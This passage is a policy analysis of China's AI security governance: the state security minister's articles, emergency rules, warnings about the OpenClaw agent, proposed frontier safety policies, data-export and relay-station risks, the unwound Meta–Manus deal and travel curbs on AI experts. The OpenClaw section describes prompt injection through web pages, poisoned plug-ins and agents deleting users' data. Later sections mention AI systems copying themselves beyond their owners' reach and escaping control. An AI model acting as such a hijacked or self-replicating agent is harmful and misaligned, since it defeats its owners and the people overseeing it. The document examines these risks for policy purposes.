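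Chen almost certainly knew of them, since he was writing in the CAC's own magazine a year after the CAC's experts issued version 2.0 and two months after Xi's speech. His ministry's duties may explain why he did not discuss malfunctioning machines. They explain less well why he left out weapons, because a terrorist using a chatbot to make a nerve agent is plainly a matter for a security service.

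He may have preferred to focus on dangers that are already visible, and CAICT also puts current problems first. If that was his reason, the ministry could accept that AI might escape control and still not consider it urgent.

Chen calls for "independent control" of core technologies, but he means control by China rather than by foreigners. He comes closest to Xi's concern when he admits that the law lags behind AI, since people can lose the ability to manage a technology even if it never acts against them. However, he does not extend this point to AI systems that act against their operators, so his list does not include the concern, even under another name.

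He could easily have included loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, which would make it a threat to political security. He may have left it out because the ministry has not made the connection, or because it leaves the subject to the CAC. The omission does not show that the MSS rejects Xi's warning.

### Beijing's reply to American calls for a slowdown

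After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Mint reported that China had dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Mint did not attribute the word to any official, and the two Chinese responses it described were narrower than a general dismissal.

Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry complained about "threat narratives" when answering a question about the danger from China, not the danger from AI. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal to contain China's AI development an "unrealistic delusion". In Mint's account, neither denied that AI could escape human control.

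Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead, so Beijing could easily object to that without discussing whether every country should slow AI development. China would have good reason to reject a slowdown that applied mainly to itself, even if it fully shared his fear of uncontrollable AI.

Xi had drawn the same distinction in July. Straight after asking for AI to stay under human control, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The September replies repeat this complaint about American motives, so they are compatible with his warning. If "fearmongering" meant that Beijing thinks the risk is imaginary, it would be hard to explain why Xi asked for measures against it two months earlier.

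Despite the warning, Xi wants safeguards to catch up without slowing AI development. His first point in Shanghai was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and spread AI through every industry. In MIRI's collection, the closest a senior leader comes to calling for restraint is Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement to the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries could produce a "grey rhino". Ding proposed rules under the United Nations but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

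Xi has not said what should happen if the safeguards fail to keep up. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed in an academic journal a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. But Zhou acknowledges that China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

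## From risk assessment to monitoring, warning and emergency response

Without a comprehensive AI law, China's safeguards depend on officials who notice a danger early and have the power to act on it. In April 2026 Chen called this work 研判和防范, "assessment and prevention". Xi had told a Politburo study session in October 2018 to strengthen the assessment and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI, a sentence that People's Daily quoted again in June 2026. Chen's clause is nearly the same, with "frontier technology" in place of "the development of AI", so he was probably extending Xi's instruction rather than presenting his ministry's own idea. Xi's wording also suggests that the risks Chen meant were harms caused by the technology.

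In the third part of his April article, Chen describes how officials should handle national security risks in general. They should watch for early signs of trouble in every important field, study each type of risk over both short and long periods, and keep policies, resources and equipment ready. He wants them to deal with serious dangers while these are still "in the bud". He concedes that China has weak links in warning, prevention and control.

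### What the plan and the law provide

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the five-year plan for 2026–30 in March 2026, a month before Chen's article appeared. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) explains that each such plan leads to provincial and local plans with more concrete policies. The Commission, which advises the US Congress, finds this plan gloomier than the previous two. Its drafters no longer describe the era as one of "peace and development".

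Part Fourteen of the plan covers national security in four chapters, on the security system, the economy, public safety and social governance. In EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to improve its system for preventing and controlling risks, coordinate work in key areas and hold officials accountable for national security. Political security comes first here too. The chapter on the security system mentions new technology only in part of a sentence, which promises more national security capacity "in emerging fields".

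The chapter does not list these fields. Chen Xiangyang of CICIR lists ten, including AI, which he may have taken from the Party recommendations on which the drafters based the plan. According to China Policy's summary, he divides the plan's security work into four parts, one of them devoted to the emerging fields, which makes these fields look more prominent than they are in the plan's text. He also thinks China is moving from "follower" to "frontrunner" in AI. If he is right, China will face some AI risks before any other country has worked out how to handle them.

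The Commission counts over 50 mentions of AI in the plan, but none are in Part Fourteen. The list of security projects there covers grain stores, oil and gas, turning coal into fuel, mineral exploration, strategic reserves and rescue centres, and disaster forecasting. The section on emergency management mostly covers natural disasters and accidents, though it also mentions "major unexpected public events", which could include an AI failure. The section on cybersecurity promises better protection for critical infrastructure and for "new technologies and new applications". A ministry that wants to monitor AI risks can cite these phrases, but the plan does not give it a project or a target.

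The amended Cybersecurity Law is more direct. The legislature's standing committee passed the amendments on 28 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Jin (2026), in *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, quotes the new Article 20, under which the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, and strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment and safety supervision" (风险监测评估和安全监管). Article 20 begins with support for research and ends with promoting AI's use and "healthy development".

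Article 20 gives these tasks to "the state" and names no agency, deadline or penalty. Elsewhere the amendments add penalties, for example for selling critical network equipment without security certification. The AI article therefore gives regulators a legal basis for monitoring AI but creates no precise duty for companies. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, proposes measures to follow the amendments in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* (2026). They include continuous risk assessment, lasting arrangements for warning, emergency handling and tracing responsibility, and clear safety duties for developers and users.

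AI entered general emergency planning a little earlier, in February 2025, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. The plan lists AI security among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The entry is weak evidence for that, because the list shows what officials should watch and includes network data security, where failures rarely kill anyone. The passages on weapons and loss of control in TC260's Framework are better evidence that the authorities fear such catastrophes.

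In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply China's general emergency system to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases in the Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. They recommend that providers automatically monitor user inputs and model outputs, and assess their own performance after an emergency.

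### OpenClaw, from first warning to draft standard

The 2026 warnings about OpenClaw show how this system works. OpenClaw is the open-source agent nicknamed "lobster", the name Chen used in September. An agent uses a language model to carry out tasks for its owner, who may give it access to email, files and other programs. OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in the year.

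No single document sets out every step from detection to review. The table combines the general rules with what happened to OpenClaw.

| Step | Who is responsible in general | What happened with OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Providers, for their own services; the industry ministry's vulnerability platform | The platform issued an early warning in February |
| Expert assessment | No single body for AI; each industry's regulators are meant to grade risks | The platform and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) described the dangers |
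| Warning | Several bodies, with no single national channel for AI | The platform, CNCERT and an industry alliance published advice in March |
| Regulatory order | The CAC for public generative AI services; other regulators in their own fields | Regulators reportedly restricted its use in state bodies; a mandatory standard is being drafted |
| Emergency response | Providers first; no lead ministry named for a national AI emergency | Organisations were to shut down misbehaving agents themselves |
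| Review | Providers, for their own response; no independent reviewer named | No reviewer named |

The industry ministry's vulnerability platform, NVDB, issued its first warning about OpenClaw in February. According to Zhang and colleagues, the warning concerned the agent's "blurred trust boundaries". OpenClaw runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can use other programs, so it may do things its owner never authorised if someone misleads it, the owner sets it up badly or an attacker takes it over.

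On the evening of 11 March the platform followed this with a list of six things to do and six to avoid. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national engineering centre for industrial control security, summarises the risks that the platform found in four kinds of use:

- in offices, attacks through the software supply chain and break-ins to a company's internal network;
- in software development and maintenance, leaks of sensitive information about devices, and attackers taking control;
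- as a personal assistant, theft of personal data;
- in financial trading, mistaken trades or the loss of the whole account.

A second notice came out the same week. The bulletin attributes it to a "national emergency management centre", presumably meaning CNCERT. It warned that OpenClaw's default settings were so weak that an attacker who found one opening could easily gain complete control. It also warned of "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Plug-ins, which owners install to give the agent new abilities, could also be poisoned.

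CNCERT also warned that, even without an attacker, OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a small but real case of an AI system acting against its user's intentions, but the passage they quote describes what "may" happen and gives no count of actual losses. Such a deletion would be a loss of control only in the everyday sense that a machine does not do what its owner wants.

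The China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed group of companies, issued its own, more specific guidance for users in March. It told organisations to monitor agents in real time and have an emergency procedure for abnormal behaviour. If they found a problem, they were to shut the agent down, trace the cause and correct it.

Central regulators had also begun to restrict OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security. Zhang and colleagues base this on a March Reuters report that cites unnamed sources. Local governments were still encouraging its use. The bulletin that covered the two warnings also reported that many localities had issued policies to support OpenClaw and one-person companies. Both the regulators and the local governments could claim to be coordinating development and security.

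In July the Standardization Administration took the first step towards a rule for everyone by adding a mandatory national standard on the basic security of agent applications to its drafting plan, the same bulletin reported on 28 July. Companies would have to follow the standard once it takes effect, whereas they may ignore a recommended one. The plan came about five months after China's first warning. That is quick for a regulator, but people had already installed the software by then.

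OpenClaw also exposed a weakness in the emergency guidelines, which are written for companies that provide AI services. Google could pause Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 because the model ran on its own computers. An open-source agent runs on its users' machines, so nobody can switch off every copy. A Chinese company that supplies the underlying model could cut off access, but users might then switch to another.

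Chen warned about such agents in September, months after the industry ministry did. In JRJ's reprint of his article, he calls their weaknesses "structural problems", so he evidently did not think users had solved them after the earlier notices.

### The remedies in Chen's two articles

Chen presents his September proposals as part of carrying out the five-year plan. Caixin (2026), in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, highlights his call to implement the plan's security reforms in full and improve AI governance more quickly. Most of his proposals concern the early steps, from noticing a risk to warning people about it.

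Chen's most concrete request is for an "AI security supervision platform" (人工智能安全监管平台), which China Daily says is meant for closer monitoring and early warning. The Chinese verb, 建立完善 ("establish and improve"), leaves it unclear whether he thinks some of the platform already exists. The platform might be a computer system for collecting reports, like the industry ministry's vulnerability platform, or a wider arrangement between ministries. Neither the China Daily account nor the one in 联合早报 names an operator.

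The platform's effects would depend heavily on which agency ran it. The CAC could add it to its existing registration of AI services. If the MSS ran it, the ministry would regularly receive information about technical problems inside Chinese AI companies, but companies might be less willing to report their own mistakes to a counter-espionage agency. Chen also wants closer coordination between departments, which suggests he expects several of them to share the work.

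He asks for regular guidance to help companies and government departments prevent security risks, according to 联合早报. The OpenClaw notices gave such guidance for one product after it had become popular. Regular guidance could cover a type of technology before a particular product caused trouble. Before publishing the guidance, officials would need to study where AI is heading, judge the risks of new technology and close loopholes promptly.

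In his April article, Chen describes a wider change in national security work, which should move from reacting after the event to "early warning, rapid reaction and proactive shaping" (主动塑造). He takes "shaping" from the October plenum's idea of "safeguarding and shaping" national security. The plan uses the same two verbs, and its chapter on public safety also calls for more prevention.

He does not explain how to shape AI risk. The measures he groups under this change include familiar police work, such as striking hard at infiltration and subversion, as well as public vigilance and a larger part in global security governance. For software, "shaping" could mean testing a product for safety, writing standards before it spreads or influencing foreign rules. It could also be used to justify questioning or investigating people who have not yet done anything illegal, on the grounds that a danger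 should be dealt with while it is still "in the bud".

By early October 2026, the measures were at very different stages.

| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration of public generative AI services | Exists, under rules of 2023 |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI services | Exist, as recommendations |
| Legal mandate to monitor and assess AI risks | In force, with no agency named |
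| Warnings about particular AI products | Exist, from several bodies |
| Mandatory security standard for AI agents | Planned; drafting approved |
| Comprehensive AI Law | Planned; the government has promised to speed it up |
| More security capacity in emerging fields | Planned for 2026–30, without a listed AI project |
| AI security supervision platform | Called for by Chen |
| Regular security guidance | Called for by Chen, though single notices exist |
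| "Proactive shaping" | Called for by Chen as a general direction |

Official statements have gone furthest on the AI Law. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up the "AI Law" itself while keeping a "dynamic balance" between development and security. The government now appears to want a comprehensive law, though scholars may still disagree about whether China needs one. Chen's request in September for faster legislation therefore matched the commission's earlier promise.

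### The proposal for frontier safety policies

Chen's platform would help officials notice a problem, while Zhang and colleagues focus on what AI companies should decide beforehand. They propose that China require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer names dangerous abilities that a future model might have and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches them.

A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to apply the measures it had already chosen, such as stronger filters, tighter protection against theft or a delayed release. The company would therefore have to decide how much risk was acceptable before it had a capable model and a launch date.

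The proposal deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the two extreme dangers that Chen left out of his list. Zhang and colleagues count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They place the thresholds in the "prevention and preparedness" phase of China's emergency system and the regular tests in "monitoring and early warning".

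Chinese regulators could impose such a requirement through an existing registration process. Under the 2023 rules, companies must register public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment. A recommended national standard issued in April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, in areas such as forbidden content, discrimination, commercial fairness and personal rights. Zhang and colleagues would add two conditions for registration. A company would need a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above its current model's abilities, and the model would have to undergo tests for catastrophic risks.

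The largest gap they find is in the existing tests, which deal mostly with content and ordinary security. In a February 2024 draft, regulators went further and asked developers to pay attention to AI that could copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. TC260 could therefore return to its own earlier idea instead of adopting one from California.

Chinese researchers have also produced some of the tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line would need more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line could stop its release or further development. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could make developers run the laboratory's tests and report the results.

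Voluntary promises have not achieved this so far. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the industry alliance in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. Yet Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the findings. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none has, and some Western signatories have also failed to do so.

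Emergency communication is another gap. Zhang and colleagues want dedicated channels between leading developers and the authorities, and want the companies to share more information with each other. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China also requires companies to report incidents, but Zhang and colleagues find that its preparation for catastrophic ones remains underdeveloped.

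They also suggest that companies that rent out computing power could watch their data centres for signs that an AI system has copied itself beyond its owner's reach, and cut the copies off from the hardware. This would work better than a stop button at the developer's office if the copies were running in data centres that cooperated.

The value of a company's safety promises depends on the quality of its tests and its willingness to keep those promises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that companies that test themselves may conceal bad results. Government tests, on the other hand, could become too rigid. Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues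 see this as a reason to put the requirements into regulation, so that a company could not drop them by itself.

A legal requirement would solve that problem but leave others. The Chinese state wants its companies to catch up with American ones, so regulators would be under pressure to set the thresholds high or accept a weak test. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight. A company cannot withdraw downloaded copies of these models, even if a later test shows that a model has crossed a red line, so almost all the protection has to come before release.

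## Protecting technology, data, firms and experts from foreign reach

Tests before release protect people from what a model can do. In his April article, Chen also wants to protect Chinese-made technology from foreigners who might steal it, buy it or hire away the experts behind it. He asks for "special protection" for the "weighty vessels of the state", a phrase that covers core know-how as well as large machines, but he does not say who should provide it or how.

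No known published document defines a programme for protecting strategic national assets or lists the assets it covers. China has laws that protect technology, data, companies and experts from foreign reach, and in 2026 the government added to them and used them more boldly. The government could use these laws to do much of what Chen asks for, but this is an inference from what the laws protect, and Chen does not make the connection himself.

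| Tool | What it guards | Who uses it | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export controls | Technologies in an official catalogue | Commerce and science ministries | A transfer of listed technology abroad | A licence, a refusal or a penalty |
| State Secrets Law | Information that an authorised body has classified | State secrecy bureaus | A leak, or foreign travel by staff with access | Discipline, prosecution or refusal of travel |
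| Counter-Espionage Law | Secrets and other material that bears on national security | The MSS and its local bureaus | Suspected espionage | Searches, detention or prosecution |
| Data export rules | "Important data" and personal information | CAC | Sending such data abroad | A security assessment or a fine |
| Foreign investment review | Control of companies in sensitive fields | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and commerce ministry | A foreign investor gaining control | Approval, conditions, a ban or an order to undo the deal |
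| Outbound investment rules | Assets that Chinese investors take abroad | NDRC and commerce ministry | An overseas investment that may affect national security | An order to stop or sell, or a fine |
| Exit and entry regulation | Technology that people could carry abroad | Commerce ministry and other central departments | A breach of technology rules that may endanger security | A ban on leaving China |

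Chen's ministry, the MSS, leads on only one of these, the Counter-Espionage Law. The commerce ministry and the NDRC control most of the others. If the MSS ran a protection programme, it would therefore have to rely on their powers or limit itself to catching spies and warning people about them.

### Technology, secrets and rare earths

The commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Giving a manufacturing process or source code to a foreign partner counts as an export, even if no goods are shipped. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for recommending content to individual users to the catalogue. This gave Beijing a say in whether a sale could include TikTok's algorithm.

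The catalogue covers less AI than one might expect. Its entry on information processing controls speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces only if they are specifically designed for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. A programming tool that works mainly in English might not need a licence under that entry.

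Two regulations from 2026 cover more than the catalogue does. The first, on the security of industrial supply chains, took effect on 7 April, the day the State Council published it. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), the regulation combines export controls and measures against foreign sanctions in one framework, and officials can also use it to examine ordinary commercial conduct that affects supply chains. A foreign supplier that stops supplying a Chinese customer might come under scrutiny even if its own government had not told it to stop.

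The other regulation, on outbound investment, has applied since 1 July. It creates a formal security review of Chinese investments abroad and related transfers of assets, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* notes that it also brings staff postings, technical guidance and training under the export control and data security rules. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to send engineers to teach a foreign subsidiary how to run a production line. Officials can order an investor to sell shares or stop investing, but the regulation does not specify which kinds of deal they would ban on security grounds, according to The Jerusalem Post.

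The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, protects information that an authorised body has formally classified at one of three levels of secrecy. The revision added rules for "work secrets", which are unclassified information that government bodies and similar organisations hold and that could cause harm if leaked. An AI model does not become a state secret just because it is valuable, so the law affects most private AI companies only when they do classified work.

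The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law expanded espionage to include stealing, buying or illegally providing documents, data and other material related to "national security and interests", even if it is not classified. The foreigner involved need not work for an intelligence service. For example, a geologist who sells a foreign mining company unpublished data on a rare-earth deposit has leaked a state secret if the data are classified. Even if they are not, MSS officers could treat the sale as espionage, provided they considered the deposit important enough to national security.

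The officers can summon the geologist, inspect his phone and computer and, with a senior local official's approval, obtain records from other organisations. They can detain him for up to 15 days for an offence too minor to prosecute. The law's weakness for researchers is that it never defines "national security and interests", so the geologist has no equivalent of the catalogue in which exporters can look up a technology before selling it.

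On 17 May 2026 the MSS warned on WeChat that foreign spy agencies were trying to obtain core technologies and sensitive data from China's rare-earth, solar, chip and AI industries. Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*, an English account of the notice, describes recruiting insiders, phishing, and methods that require no contact with a Chinese employee, such as collecting information that organisations have left on open websites or buying stolen data on the dark web. The ministry blamed lax managers and staff who put convenience before secrecy. It asked for regular technical inspections and risk assessments, and for strict compliance with the ban on photographing classified papers or sending them online.

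The account gives no example of a theft, so it is better evidence of what the MSS wants to protect than of how much China has lost. The MSS had already warned about stolen rare-earth secrets and hybrid seeds, in statements Cowhig translated in June 2024. The list of industries is still useful because it is close to what a register of "weighty vessels" might contain, and it comes from Chen's ministry a month after he asked for the vessels' protection.

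### Data and the AI relay stations

The CAC is the main regulator for companies that want to send sensitive data abroad. "Important data" (重要数据) legally means data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked or altered. Under the CAC's March 2024 rules, a company must pass a security assessment before it exports any important data. It also needs one if, since 1 January of the current year, it has sent abroad personal information on more than a million people, or sensitive personal information, such as medical records, on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers require a standard contract or a certificate, or are exempt.

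The rules significantly ease the burden on companies by not requiring them to treat their data as "important" for this purpose unless the authorities have told them to or have published a designation. But the assessment works only if a company knows it is exporting data and declares it. In June 2026 the MSS warned about a type of service that could send data abroad without its customers noticing.

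Its subject was the "AI relay station" (AI中转站), which Sinocism translates as "transfer station". These stations sell access to many Chinese and foreign models through one account. The station forwards each customer's question to the company that runs the model and sends back the answer, so everything the customer types goes through a middleman's computers.

Chinese users have good reasons to accept this. The ministry's post, *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), which Xinhua reprinted on 8 June, lists low prices, Chinese payment methods, a choice of models and a way around restrictions on foreign ones, and acknowledges that the stations fill a gap in the market. That gap exists because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, research published in May by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found stations selling access to Claude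 for as little as a tenth of the official price, some of them openly on the shopping site Taobao.

The MSS describes four dangers:

- the station keeps what users type, and may sell it to other developers as training data;
- it substitutes a cheap model for the expensive one the customer paid for, so the answers are worse;
- it hides a "backdoor" through which criminals can put malicious code on the user's device, steal passwords or take control;
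- it sends the data to servers abroad without the security assessment that the law requires, which may expose personal information, trade secrets or even state secrets.

Substituting cheap models is more consumer fraud than espionage, but the last danger fits Chen's concern with foreign theft. An engineer at a chip company who pastes part of a design into a relay station to find a mistake may have exported it. Nobody would have applied for an assessment, because the employer did not know about the transfer and the station was operating outside the rules.

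The post is a warning. It bans no service and gives no names or number of victims. The ministry advises people to use properly authorised platforms, remove sensitive details before submitting anything, change access keys regularly and report suspected theft of state secrets to its hotline, 12339. It leaves enforcement to others and refers to the CAC's campaign against improper uses of AI.

The MSS objects to unlicensed middlemen, and the risks it lists would arise with Chinese models too, so TechRadar goes too far in presenting the warning as part of a purge of foreign models. In practice, though, a user who follows the advice and looks for an authorised platform will mostly find Chinese models. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) more carefully describes Beijing as extending its attention from AI developers to the services that connect people with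 AI.

Some of China's best-known AI companies may be under similar suspicion. In September Gizmodo reported that the CAC was looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' questions to Claude, which would make them relay stations themselves, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). There are no reports that the CAC has confirmed the inquiry.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

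Selling a company, unlike theft, is normally lawful, so Beijing's main tool for controlling foreign acquisitions is a security review of foreign investment, under measures that took effect in 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) houses the office that runs the reviews and leads the system jointly with the commerce ministry.

Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that an investor can have control without a majority of the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties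 have already completed the deal, officials can order them to undo it.

In April 2026 the office used this power against the American company Meta, which had bought Manus, a Singapore-based AI agent company with Chinese founders. The table shows which details come from public statements and which from press reports.

| Date | Event | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology is set up; its engineers later build an early version of Manus | Press for the engineers' role |
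| Spring 2025 | Manus raises $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark | Company |
| Mid-2025 | It moves its headquarters and core team to Singapore | Press |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus and Meta announce the takeover without a price; estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion | Companies; press for the price |
| 8 January 2026 | The commerce ministry says it will assess the deal under rules on exports, technology, data and investment | Official |
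| March 2026 | Authorities restrict the travel of two co-founders | Press |
| 27 April 2026 | The review office prohibits the investment and orders the parties to undo it | Official |
| June 2026 | Early investors plan to buy Manus back for $2 billion | Press |
| July 2026 | Tencent negotiates to become the largest shareholder | Press |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta | Company |
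| 1 September 2026 | Manus announces that it is independent again | Company |

The order was one sentence long. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations" but does not mention any danger to national security or any technology. The parties could not appeal because the Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final.

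It is not obvious why China had authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs the argument from the law's coverage of investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and from the office's decision to prohibit the acquisition of the Manus "project" instead of naming the Singapore company. The office may therefore have treated the product, team and technology as a single undertaking that began in Beijing and remained Chinese after its owners moved it to Singapore. The lawyer admits that this is only a plausible reading, because the order does not define what the project includes or how strong a connection with China is required.

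The reasons for the ban must also be inferred. Zhou, a partner-level practitioner at the Beijing firm JunHe, suggests four: the loss of important AI technology, the movement of data and skilled people abroad, an apparent attempt to escape Chinese rules by moving to Singapore, and competition with the United States. All four are plausible, but Beijing has publicly applied only the investment review. The commerce ministry's January statement listed export control and data rules among the things to check, but no agency has announced that Meta or Manus broke them.

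A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed takeover is hard to reverse, so the decision was meant to deter similar deals and build leverage before a summit between Xi and President Trump. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* relays this remark and adds that Meta had already put the technology into some of its own products. Meta went further in undoing the deal than the source expected. By June it had separated its operations from those of Manus and stopped sharing data with it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026).

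The sums are less certain than the dates. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) describes a planned $2 billion buyback involving Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund. Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (2026) reports that the original investors did buy Meta's shares, but gives no price. The website, which relies on other outlets, also reports that Manus then announced a new funding round of more than $500 million on 8 October.

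Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that some users temporarily lost access during the separation and had to back up and restore their data. The founders still run the company. Manus had closed its services in China before the takeover, but by late September it was hiring for 11 kinds of job and building a team to make products for Chinese customers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

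From Beijing's point of view this is a good result, because a promising company is no longer American-owned and is returning to the Chinese market. But Meta's engineers had months to learn how the product worked, and the order cannot undo that. If the aim was to protect know-how, the review came too late, and its main value is in deterring other founders from moving to Singapore and selling their companies.

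The United States has used similar powers against a Chinese owner. It forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, leaving it with a stake of just under 20%. Chambers finds that the two cases raised much the same concerns about data and foreign control but followed very different procedures. Congress published its reasons, and ByteDance could challenge the law up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in January 2025, while Meta received one sentence. The lawyer supposes that officials and the parties negotiated before the ban, since the Chinese rules allow this, but nobody has published a record of such talks.

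### Experts who want to travel

China can now stop people from leaving the country because of technology they might take with them. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, which the government announced on 31 July 2026 and which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in Sinocism's translation, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or similar rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

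Officials explained that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. The department that imposes an exit ban must normally notify the person in writing, giving the reasons and the ways to challenge it. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*. Withholding notice could easily become normal practice in cases involving secret technology, and travellers would then learn of the ban at the airport.

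The ban is also open-ended, because the clause on technology sets no time limit. The same article sets a limit of between six months and three years for people detained for obtaining travel documents by deception or crossing the border illegally, and for those whose offences abroad harmed national security.

The regulation applies to someone who has already broken a rule. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that it does not create a completely new system of exit approval. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) treats the regulation as part of a wider effort to enforce export controls that also includes more court cases.

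Press reports describe a much broader practice. They all depend on unnamed sources, and the government has not confirmed them.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, though they had not banned travel there. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) attributes the advice to officials' fears that travellers would reveal China's progress, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

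Soon afterwards, Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that executives at DeepSeek, whose models had just made it famous, had imposed limits on some research staff. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the limits were the managers' idea or the state's, or how many of about 130 employees they affected. "National treasure" is the reporters' own phrase, so it does not show that DeepSeek is among Chen's protected assets.

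In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for foreign travel. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials now also select people at private firms, based on their importance to the country regardless of rank. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

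On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Two of its sources said officials had already told several specialists about this, and other sources expected the list to grow. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026) reports outside observers' guess that the real purpose is to stop whole families from leaving for good.

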